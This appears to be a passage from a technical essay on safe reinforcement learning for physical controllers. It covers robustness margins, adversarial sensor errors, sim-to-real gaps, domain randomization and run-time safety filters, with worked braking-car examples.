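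The reason lies in how a squared cost averages over an uncertain state. If x̂ is the estimate and P the variance of its error, then:

E[x²] = x̂² + P

In a linear system, the actions don't affect P. The controller can only influence x̂², so the best rule for a known state is also the best rule to apply to the estimate.

This argument fails for a collision cost, which jumps at the point of contact instead of growing smoothly. Suppose the belief gives a 90% chance that the obstacle is 37 m away and a 10% chance that it is 33 m away. The mean is 36.6 m, so a policy that treats the mean as the truth doesn't brake yet. But there is a 10% chance that it is already too late to stop. A controller with a collision budget of 0.001 should have braked earlier, which requires using the spread of the belief as well as its mean. The argument also fails when actions affect how well the sensors work, for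 instance when a drone can turn its camera toward an obstacle.

Designing the estimator and controller separately can produce a fragile system, even where this approach is optimal on average. A linear-quadratic controller that measures the full state exactly has guaranteed robustness margins. The system remains stable if the actuators are half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any factor. It also tolerates a phase error of up to 60°, which allows for some delay. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

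The proof is a single example with two state variables, one input and one output. Let m be the real strength of the actuator divided by its assumed strength, q the weight on state errors in the cost, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system can be stable only if:

1 − (f + d − 4)/(2fd) < m < 1 + 1/(fd)

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24, and m must lie between 0.875 and 1.056. An actuator 6% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of about 0.01% is enough. Some choices of q and σ make the margin arbitrarily small.

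Many LQG controllers have comfortable margins, but engineers have to check each one. Doyle's result also matters for reinforcement learning, even though neural policies are not linear. His example is a well-posed control problem, and an algorithm that solved it perfectly would arrive at the same fragile behaviour, so better training on the same problem would not help. The result also strengthens the case for treating perception as the main danger, because it links sensing to deployment shift. A system that tolerates a twofold error in its actuators when it measures the state exactly may tolerate only a few percent when it has to estimate the state from noisy readings.

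### Why constrained policies end up at the safety limit

Constrained training can leave a policy with no margin for sensor error. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a constrained MDP "tempting" if some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one. Other problems don't need the constraint, since maximising reward already gives a safe policy.

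They proved that in a tempting problem the best policy uses up the whole cost limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and the supposedly best policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 500, while an unsafe policy has a cost of 23 and a reward of 600. A controller could choose between them at random at the start of each run, using the unsafe one 10% of the time. Its expected cost would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, which is within the limit, and its expected reward would be 510, so the supposedly best policy was not the best. The same argument works for any policy whose cost is below the limit.

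The theorem concerns expected cost and assumes that the controller can mix policies in this way, although Liu and colleagues say that a single policy can reach the limit exactly in most environments.

If a policy's safety cost is already at the limit, any observation error that increases the cost will break the limit. An error that raises the reward above what any safe policy can earn must also break it, yet an operator who monitors only task performance would see an improvement.

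To model these errors, Liu and colleagues built on the state-adversarial decision process that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function ν that replaces the true state s with an observation ν(s) within a distance ε of s. The policy acts on ν(s), while the system continues from s. For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful ν is itself a decision problem in which the "action" is the false observation, so standard methods can search for it. Liu and colleagues looked for errors that increase cost, whereas earlier work had looked for errors that reduce reward.

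They also derived an upper bound on the harm from a wrong observation at a single step:

added cost ≤ 2Lε · (p·C + γC/(1 − γ))

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. C is the highest cost of any one step, and p is the highest probability that some action leads straight into an unsafe state. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99), or about 9.9. The highest possible total cost is C/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound allows one small error to cause about a tenth of that cost.

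The bound is this loose because it assumes the highest cost at every later step, which contributes 99 of the 99.1 in the brackets. Liu and colleagues take the p term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states, but reducing p to zero here lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90. Their bound for errors throughout a run is even looser. With the same numbers, it allows an added cost of about 20,600 when the highest possible total is 100, and Lε would have to be a thousand times smaller to bring it down to about 1. The formulas show that smoother policies and smaller errors limit the harm, but the bounds are of little use for certifying a real controller.

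### Observation errors in six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues then measured the effect in simulation with a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot. In the Run tasks, the robot is rewarded for moving fast along a corridor, and each step outside the corridor or above a speed limit adds 1 to its cost. In the Circle tasks, it is rewarded for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted region. The cost limit was 5 per run. They trained the policies using PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty on cost, and averaged the results over five training runs with 50 test runs each. Errors could change each number in the observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

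In the table, "random" means errors drawn evenly from the permitted range, and "worst" is the highest average cost under any of the harmful errors tested. The last two columns show results for policies trained on errors chosen to maximise cost, a form of worst-case training.

| Task | Reward | Cost, no errors | Cost, random | Cost, worst | Reward after worst-case training | Cost, worst, after worst-case training |
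|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 506 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 270 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 310 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 122 | 9.0 |

In Car-Run, the worst errors raised the cost from 0.16 to 184. A run lasts 200 steps, so the car was breaking a safety rule 92% of the time, yet its reward rose from 561 to 625. Errors chosen to reduce the reward lowered it to 497 and brought the cost down to zero. A robustness test that measures only lost reward would therefore miss the danger.

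The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. The trained Car-Run policy had a cost of 0.16, well below the cost limit of 5. It may still have driven just below the speed limit, which adds nothing to the cost but means a small error in measured speed is enough to break the rule. Similarly, the braking car had no collisions in normal use but only 1.7 m to spare.

The weakness affects several training algorithms, though its severity varies. Three other constrained methods also produced policies that were nearly always safe with accurate readings but exceeded the limit under harmful errors. One of them, CVPO, reached a cost of 23 in Car-Run instead of 184.

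Worst-case training eliminated the problem in Car-Run but reduced reward by 10%. In the other five tasks, the worst cost found still exceeded the limit of 5, and reward fell by 12% in Ant-Run, 24% in Drone-Run, 35% in Ant-Circle, 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle. A second version, trained on errors that maximise reward, stayed within the limit in three of the six tasks.

Zhang and colleagues penalise a policy during training if observation errors change its choice of action. When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to the constrained problem, the worst cost in Car-Run fell to 14, but it was above 55 in every other task.

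A later test produced a different ranking. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested policies released by Liu and colleagues with a different set of harmful errors. These errors were as large as 0.10, twice the earlier range for the car and four times the earlier range for the drone. In Car-Circle, the policies from worst-case training had costs of 65 and 67, compared with 97 for the standard policy. In Drone-Run, their costs were 108 and 210, higher than the standard policy's 66. The best version of the penalty method reduced the costs to 0.8 in Car-Circle and 0 in Drone-Run, where it earned only about half the reward. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results show that protection against errors of one size does not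 always extend to larger ones.

### Ordinary noise and the worst case

Random sensor errors can also make controllers unsafe in simulation, so the main objection to the worst-case results, that real sensor errors are not chosen to cause accidents, is only partly right there. Random errors alone pushed the cost above the limit in four of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, as the table shows. When Fan and colleagues applied random errors of up to 0.10, the average cost rose from nearly zero to 12 in Drone-Circle, 34 in Car-Run, 39 in Car-Circle and 129 in Drone-Run.

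However, random errors are also much easier to train for. When Liu and colleagues included them in training, the cost under random errors fell to between 1.0 and 3.7 in five tasks and to 7.3 in Drone-Circle. Reward fell by at most 4% in five tasks and by 25% in Ant-Circle. A designer who expects only this kind of noise can therefore get most of the protection, usually with little loss of reward. In Car-Run, the same training gave no protection against the worst errors, under which the cost remained at 184.

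Bias lies between these cases, and neither paper tests it separately. A constant offset of 0.05 is within the range Liu and colleagues allowed, but unlike random errors, it doesn't cancel over time. A speedometer that always reads slightly low could keep a car above the speed limit for a whole journey. Training on independent random errors does not prepare a policy for this kind of bias.

Fan and colleagues found random errors harmless on a real robot. They trained a small wheeled robot to drive around an indoor track using a camera and measurements of its speed and turning rate. Software compressed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the researchers added errors to these numbers and to the two measurements. The robot never left the track in five runs with random errors of up to 0.1, or in nine runs with random errors up to twice as large. With harmful errors of up to 0.1, it left the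 track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the 300 steps.

Fourteen runs without an exit could occur even with a true exit rate of nearly 20%. The errors were also artificial changes to a compressed image, which may not resemble glare, dirt on the lens or a frozen camera. One likely reason for the difference from the simulated tasks is that random changes to 130 numbers mostly cancel out, while harmful ones all push in the same direction.

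*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (Kong and Fresca, 2026) provides stronger evidence that some controllers tolerate heavy noise. It tests flow control on a simulated cylinder in a stream, where vortices break away from alternate sides and make the forces on the cylinder oscillate. The controller reads the sideways force and rotates the cylinder to reduce a combination of drag and sideways force. It reduced this measure by 3.83% with accurate readings and by 3.63% with random noise as large as 59% of the signal's normal variation.

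This controller was a simple rule with two coefficients, which the researchers had derived from a learned model, not a neural policy. Its rotations had a maximum size, so a bad reading could do only limited damage. The score also changed gradually, with no equivalent of a collision or a speed limit. The researchers used only one random sequence of noise for each noise level and starting condition.

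Another test in the same paper had a very different result. In this test, a neural policy with a learned correction used eight sensors and eight actuators to calm a chaotic wave. At one setting, noise about as large as the signal raised the cost from 65 to 136. Kong and Fresca added a linear estimator, similar to a Kalman filter, that predicts the next sensor values from its previous estimate and the last action, and gives each new reading a weight of one tenth. In a separate set of runs, adding the estimator cut the cost from 135 to 75 without retraining the controller.

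This is good evidence for improving perception, though a separate estimator isn't the only way to do it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning on this benchmark, which includes the sensor noise, reached a cost of 72 without the estimator after about ten million simulated steps. Some safety filters also explicitly account for measurement error.

### When the sensors are not the main fault

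Sensor faults are easy to see in recorded data, so engineers can spend a long time on them while missing a larger fault. This happened with the ball-balancing cart. The engineer repaired connections, corrected the timing and reduced other problems one by one. Each fix improved performance, but the cart still jerked back and forth, and a conventional controller took 8 to 20 seconds to steady the ball.

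According to *Everything Worked. That Was the Problem*, the main fault was in the simulator. It treated the controller's output as a force, but on the real motor the output set the speed. The simulated force was also seven to nine times too large. After the engineer corrected the model, the conventional controller steadied the ball in about 2 seconds and the learned policy moved smoothly, even though the sensors were as noisy and slow as before.

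## Differences between training and deployment as the main danger

The ball-balancing cart moved badly because its controller was trained on a simulated cart that responded differently from the real one. The braking car can fail for the same reason. Its policy starts braking 35 m from the obstacle, which is enough if the car can decelerate at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 35), or about 11 m/s. This happens even though the range reading is exact and the reward penalises contact.

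A sensor error of 2 m led to an impact at only 2 m/s. Even a slightly wet road can cause a collision, because any deceleration below 5.7 m/s², about 5% less than the designers assumed, uses up the whole margin.

Other safeguards often rely on the same mistaken assumption. A safety filter that brakes at the calculated stopping distance of 33.3 m would let the car hit the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. A Kalman filter also bases its predictions on the assumed dynamics. Training on a real car would not solve the problem if it all took place on dry roads.

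The argument for treating changed environments as the main danger is that designers have evidence about a policy only under the conditions where they tested it, which are usually the training conditions. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, acknowledges in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

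### How training exploits a simulator

Training tends to select policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. The algorithm keeps the policy with the highest simulated score, which can be high because the policy is good or because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose a thousand candidate policies are equally good in reality, and each simulated score has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the policy with the highest simulated score will look about 3.2 points better than it is.

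*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning will inevitably find and exploit even the smallest inaccuracies in a simulator. It proposes building the simulator through a two-player game. One player searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference.

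Many policies trained in a simulator do work outside it. But Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) say in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy could perform well simply by exploiting modelling errors, and that running it on a real robot could endanger people nearby. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected machine learning behaviour, including programs that learned to play hide-and-seek and repeatedly exploited bugs in their simulated physics. Such exploits are easy to see on video, but a walking robot's reliance on slightly too much simulated friction is harder to spot, because its gait may look normal until it reaches a real floor.

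### Four kinds of difference

Da and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into differences in observation, action, dynamics and reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and lists common remedies for each part. The table applies this division to the braking car.

| Difference | Typical causes | Example | Common remedies |
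|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Missing, noisy or delayed readings; different resolution or calibration | Spray from the wet road hides the obstacle from the range sensor | Vary the simulated sensors; combine several types of sensor |
| Action | Delays; simplified commands; imperfect execution | The brakes respond 0.1 s late, so the car travels 2 m further and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s | Model the delay; disturb actions during training |
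| Dynamics | Wrong or missing physics | The tyres allow only 4 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s | Vary the physical parameters; correct the simulator with real data |
| Reward | Situations missing from the simulator; delayed actions that change the outcome | No simulated car follows behind, so the reward has no penalty for braking too hard for following traffic | Refine the reward with data from the real system |

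Rewards differ between training and deployment partly because researchers often design the reward around the simulator they have, as Da and colleagues point out. Anything missing from the simulator is likely to be missing from the reward. A policy can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

The dynamics alone can differ in many ways. Aljalbout and colleagues list joints with play in them, parts that bend, friction that changes with speed, and wear. A motor's torque also depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages, but simulators rarely model this. A robot may therefore have less torque than it had in simulation just when it needs a fast correction.

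Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the loss in a policy's score, which Da and colleagues measure, from the reality gap, which is how much the two environments themselves differ. For the dynamics, this is:

reality gap = E[D(P_train(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a))]

D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average covers the states and actions that occur in the real system. A large reality gap can be harmless, as when a wet road makes no difference to a car that never has to brake hard. But a gap that is small on average can be dangerous if the simulator gets emergency braking wrong, because such braking takes up only a few seconds in thousands of hours of driving. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact simulator is unachievable, and unnecessary as long as the policy tolerates the differences.

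### How small errors compound

*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (2017) describes how a simulator's inaccuracies accumulate over many steps until the simulated path diverges from the real one.

Suppose that at each step there is a probability ε that the real next state differs from the simulated one, and that anything can happen after the first difference. After t steps, the real run still matches the simulated one with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the real return can fall below the simulated return by as much as:

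1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The shortfall can reach 9 points when ε = 0.001 and 50 points when ε = 0.01.

This is a worst case, and feedback often keeps errors much smaller. Suppose the real self-balancing scooter tilts 0.1° more at every step than the simulated one. If nothing corrects the tilt, it grows by 20% per step, and after 20 steps the two tilts differ by 0.1 × (1.2²⁰ − 1)/0.2, or 18.7°. With the controller that halves the tilt at every step, they never differ by more than 0.2°. A walking robot can therefore tolerate a fairly inaccurate simulator as long as it can still correct itself, but feedback cannot help the car on the wet road because it is already braking as hard as it can.

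Compounding errors also make simulators hard to check. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, then uses each prediction as input for the next. Networks trained to predict one step were more accurate one step ahead, but those trained on their own eight-step predictions were more accurate after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, in all ten recorded episodes. A network with 30% of its weights removed kept 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% after two seconds.

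Better predictions did not reliably produce better walking. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from a separate physics model of the robot. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed in the physics model, while the original produced policies that walked.

Every network that Singh trained from scratch led to policies that fell or stood still. The main set of training recordings contained only 200 seconds of walking, and the robot never fell in it. A network trained only on those recordings has no examples of falls, which a safe policy must avoid. Singh used no real robot, so the results concern transfer from one simulator to another, and they cover only one gait on flat ground.

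### Measuring, randomizing and adapting

Engineers usually begin with system identification. They run the machine, record its response and choose simulator parameters that reproduce the recording. For the car, one full stop from 20 m/s in 33.3 m gives a deceleration of v²/2d = 6 m/s² for those tyres on that road.

Simulations often need a separate model of the robot's motors. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, used an actuator net, a neural network that imitates how a motor responds to commands. Before the team added it, their policy had significant trouble on the real robot.

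Identification doesn't require simulating everything in detail. *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* describes a robot that learned to pivot an object in its grip. A simple simulator that modelled the main sources of uncertainty, including how the robot carries out its actions, produced a better policy for the real robot than high-fidelity simulators did.

Domain randomization deals with what remains uncertain. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a set of physical parameters ξ at random, and the algorithm looks for one policy that does well on average:

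maximise E[J_ξ(π)]

Suppose the car's maximum deceleration varies between 4 and 7 m/s² during training, a collision carries a very large penalty, and the policy observes only distance and speed. The policy will learn to start braking about 50 m from the obstacle. On the original dry road, the car will stop almost 17 m short of it.

The same trade-off between robustness and speed appears on real drones. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports tests on two racing quadcopters of different sizes, with policies trained in simulation on parameters varied by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Policies trained without variation failed on the real drones, and more variation made the policies more robust but slower. A single network trained on both designs could fly both drones, though somewhat more slowly than networks trained for one of them.

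Averaging over conditions also requires judging how likely each one is. Planning with a robust decision process avoids this by assuming the worst dynamics in a given set. The SPiDR method makes the safety constraint stricter where the simulator's predictions are uncertain.

A policy with memory can lose less speed, because it can infer the road conditions from how the car responds to braking. Suppose the car brakes fully for 0.2 seconds when it is 60 m from the obstacle. It slows by 1.2 m/s on the dry road and by 0.8 m/s on the wet one. If the speed sensor can detect the difference, the policy can keep braking on the wet road, where the car now needs 46 m to stop and has 56 m left. On the dry road, the policy can release the brakes and brake later.

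In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen et al. (2021) model the simulator as a family of MDPs with different values for unknown quantities such as friction, and the real system as one member of that family. They prove that, under mild conditions, domain randomization can succeed without any real training data. Their theory also shows that it is important for the policy to have memory. The proof does not cover a real system outside the family.

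Memory can also replace a missing sensor. The robot in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cannot measure its body's velocity directly, so its policy infers the velocity from a history of other readings.

Engineers can also continue training on the real machine. This can correct errors caused by conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it exposes the machine to the falls and wear that simulation was meant to avoid. Many recent projects on legged robots skip this step and run the policy on the hardware exactly as it was trained in simulation.

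### Legged robots, humanoids and racing drones

Direct transfer from training to deployment now works on many machines, which is the best argument against treating changed environments as the main danger. Figure reports that ten of its humanoids walked with the same network, without adjustments for individual robots, but its own account doesn't include the number of falls or hours of walking.

*HuMBLE* (2026), a project with the humanoids Atlas and Unitree G1, shows how problems on real robots reveal what designers should have varied in simulation. When the team first ran the final policy on a real G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff, so the team added random bumps to the simulated ground. On Atlas, a linkage in the ankle tended to stick, and the team responded by varying joint friction.

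| Robot | What training varied |
|---|---|
| Quadruped, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* | Foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, link masses from 80% to 130%, centre of mass, terrain, random pushes |
| Humanoid, *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* | Body mass from −2 to +5 kg, centre of mass by up to 10 cm in each direction, joint friction and damping, motor strength (70% to 100% for walking) |
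| Atlas and G1, *HuMBLE* | Link masses, centre of mass, joint friction, errors in joint zero positions, ground roughness |
| Figure 02, Figure | Physical properties of each robot, motor behaviour, terrain, trips, slips and shoves |

A drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 provided an independent test. A drone built by the organisers, running a controller from a team at Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The controller is a small neural network trained in simulation that sends commands directly to the motors (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). The drone reached up to 100 km/h, and its fastest run took 16.56 seconds.

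Training varied the parameters of the flight model by 15% to 55%. The drone remained stable on its fastest lap, even though the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the nominal model and at times fell outside a range of ±30%. After a crash or repair, the team flew a lap with one of its safer networks and used camera images from that lap to recalculate the camera's angle, a form of system identification at the track.

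The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the position estimates from the camera. A simulator good enough for training may therefore still predict risk poorly. The result also supports the view that perception deserves attention first. The most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, which was enough to win a race but would be far too low for a passenger vehicle. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or development problems.

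### How much an octorotor lost on transfer

Few studies measure the same safety quantities in simulation and in reality. *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) does so for an eight-rotor drone. A conventional controller steered the drone between waypoints. Every half second, a policy trained with PPO adjusted the target velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction to counteract the wind.

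During training, the researchers varied the flight direction and the wind's strength and direction, and added noise to the observations. They then flew a similar real drone four times along an E-shaped route and once along a longer one. For a fair comparison, they let the drone drift at the end of some flights, estimated the wind from its movement and repeated the flights in simulation with that wind. The table shows how far the drone strayed from the straight line between waypoints, with averages for the E-shaped flights.

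| Route | Mean deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m away | Time more than 5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped, simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% | 0% |
| E-shaped, real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% | 0% |
| Long, simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% | 0% |
| Long, real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% | 0% |

The mean deviation was 2.4 times as large in reality as in simulation on both routes. Whether this is unsafe depends on the space available. Coursey and colleagues trained the policy for a corridor extending 2 m from the line, and the real drone was outside it for about a sixth to a fifth of the time. They consider the result adequate for a 5 m corridor, but on the long route the drone came within 2 cm of leaving that corridor.

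To find the cause, the researchers compared the distribution of each measurement in simulated and real flights. The drone's heading stood out because the simulated drone always faced the same way, whereas the real autopilot turned the drone toward each new waypoint. A neural network trained to predict the next state in simulation made its largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

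The main difference was therefore a setting in the autopilot. The researchers had used domain randomization for the wind, which they expected to be difficult, but had not deliberately varied the heading because they assumed they could hold it constant on the real drone.

The study cannot show how much of the loss came from the learned policy, because the real autopilot also differed from the simulated conventional controller and the paper reports no real flights without the policy. The wind was only about 4 m/s on the long route, although the controller was designed mainly for strong wind.

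### Two thrashing humanoids

Two videos from 2025 may show humanoid controllers operating in conditions their designers had not planned for. Press accounts often confuse the two videos, and neither has a published engineering investigation.

The first had been circulating since 4 May 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Robot goes berserk*. It appears to show a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.8 m tall and weighing 47 kg, attached to a crane in a test facility. The robot suddenly swings its arms and legs close to two workers, but nobody is hurt.

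A popular explanation is that a tether on the robot's head disturbed its balance, the controller reacted as if the robot were falling, and the tether kept the corrections from working. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* attributes it to a YouTube channel and treats it as a possibility. Fox News presented it as fact, citing unnamed engineers and experts. TechSpot reported that the cause was unclear and that Unitree had not commented. None of these reports identifies the program that was running, so it isn't known whether the controller was a learned policy.

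The second video came from REK, a robot-fighting company in San Francisco. Its founder, Cix Liv, posted it on 19 July 2025. The company's robot, DeREK, thrashed while hanging from a crane until the crane fell over. Liv blamed human error and wrote, in a post quoted by Futurism, that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

This account comes from the operator itself. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Ngo calls the robot an H1, while Futurism thought it looked like a G1, another Unitree model. A later Fox News article placed DeREK in a factory in China, the reported setting of the May incident.

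Liv's explanation does not fit the May video. According to Boing Boing (2025), the robot in that video stopped moving once a worker lifted it into the air.

Roboticists normally use "policy" for a learned controller, so Liv's wording suggests that DeREK was running one. But Liv did not say who had made it or how. If the policy had been trained only with DeREK's feet on the ground, hanging from a crane would be a severe change from training. Leg movements that normally restore balance would have little effect on the body's tilt, and the policy might keep making larger corrections. A hand-written balance controller could fail in the same way, so even if Liv is right, the incident is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. Checking that the feet were carrying weight before starting the policy would probably have prevented the incident.

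## Safety filters that check the controller's actions at run time

Checking that DeREK's feet carried weight would have worked whatever program was moving its legs. Many control theorists want a check of this kind on every action. They think nobody should trust a trained policy alone, because a neural network has too many possible inputs to test and too many parameters to read. A flawed reward, a frozen sensor and a wet road are different problems, but each does harm only when the controller takes an action that leads to an unsafe state. A small separate component can check for such actions without information about how the policy works or why it went wrong.

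*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, regardless of the pilot's condition.

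This separation also makes safety easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter does not become harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not check it again each time they change that controller. Commercial aviation sets strict requirements for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so testing alone cannot establish such a rate for a neural policy, whereas a braking rule that fits on one line can be checked by mathematical proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the main controller, and see the filter as an addition to it.

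### States from which the system can stay safe

A filter has to intervene while it can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but it cannot stop in time. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can make a later failure unavoidable.

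Control theorists therefore include a state in the safe set only if some available sequence of actions can keep the system from ever failing. For the braking car, the gap to the obstacle must be at least the stopping distance v²/2a, which is 33.3 m at 20 m/s. The main kinds of filter differ in how they find the boundary of this set and in what they do near it.

### Backup controllers

One kind of filter keeps a simple backup controller ready, such as "brake fully and stay stopped". At each step, the filter simulates the policy's proposed action followed by the backup. If the simulated path avoids every unsafe state and ends where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

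*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs of this type. In model predictive shielding, the simulation follows the policy for one control step before the backup begins. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 m in one step and then needs 33.3 m to stop, so the backup takes over once the gap is below 35.3 m.

Such a filter can interrupt a policy that was acting safely. Suppose the policy would steer into an empty lane when the obstacle is 30 m away. If the car drove for one more step and then braked hard, it would crash, so the filter stops the car, even though it could have driven past. Kim and colleagues attribute this conservatism to the filter judging safety by what the backup could do rather than what the policy would do next.

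Gatekeeper reduces the problem by trying later times for the switch to the backup. If the policy drives for three seconds before the backup brakes, the car has already passed the obstacle, and the filter can accept the plan. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does. However, the filter must then predict the policy, the car and the traffic correctly for three seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

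The third design, Backup CBF, uses the backup to work out which states are recoverable but never switches to it. Instead, it adjusts the policy's action just enough to keep the system in those states.

### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety requirements concern the order of events. For example, an insulin pump might have to wait two hours after a large dose before it gives another. Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. They then describe the system as a finite table of states and moves, and a program works backward from the forbidden states to find every move that could lead to one. The remaining moves are permitted, and the list of them is called a shield.

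The braking car illustrates the method when distance is measured in cells of road and speed in cells per step. At each step, the car can keep its speed or change it by one. If the car has five free cells ahead and keeps a speed of three, it will have two cells left but need at least 2 + 1 = 3 to stop, so the shield forbids this move. If it slows to two, it will have three cells left and need only one to stop, so the shield allows it.

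The guarantee is absolute if the table describes the real system correctly. Goodall (2026) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that such guarantees depend on strong prior knowledge, such as exact dynamics or a formal abstraction of them. Researchers, including Goodall, now also use "shield" for filters that switch to a backup controller and involve no temporal logic.

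### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backward from collisions in systems with continuous motion. It finds all states from which no action can prevent a collision if the disturbance is the worst the designers allow for. For a car heading straight towards a stationary obstacle, these are the states in which the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration under that disturbance.

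For most systems, a computer has to solve the problem on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid for the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points, while one for the angles and speeds of a humanoid's 29 joints would have 10¹¹⁶. Engineers therefore often enclose the reachable states in simple shapes that are quick to compute, although these shapes also contain some states the system cannot reach.

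### Control barrier functions

The car's backup controller does nothing at 36 m and brakes fully at 35 m. A control barrier function gives a smoother response by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Let h be the distance left over after a full stop:

h = gap − v²/2a

The gap shrinks at the rate v. If the car brakes with deceleration u, its speed falls at the rate u, so h changes at the rate:

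dh/dt = −v + (v/a) · u

The barrier condition requires that h lose no more than a fixed share of its value per second:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Under this condition h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), and so it never reaches zero. Putting the two expressions together gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At a gap of 45 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with a = 6 and α = 1, the spare distance h is 11.7 m and the required braking is 6 × (1 − 0.58) = 2.5 m/s². The filter substitutes 2.5 m/s² if the policy proposes no braking, but changes nothing if the policy proposes 4 m/s². While h is positive, the required braking stays below 6 m/s², so the brakes can supply it.

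The constant α sets how early the filter acts. With α = 1, it starts to require some braking when the gap falls below 53.3 m, whereas with α = 12 it starts only at 35 m, where the policy brakes anyway. A digital controller limits how large α can be. In the version for discrete steps, h must keep at least the fraction 1 − αΔt of its value over a step of length Δt, so steps of 0.1 seconds limit α to 10. With α = 10, the filter starts at 35.3 m, the same gap at which model predictive shielding took over.

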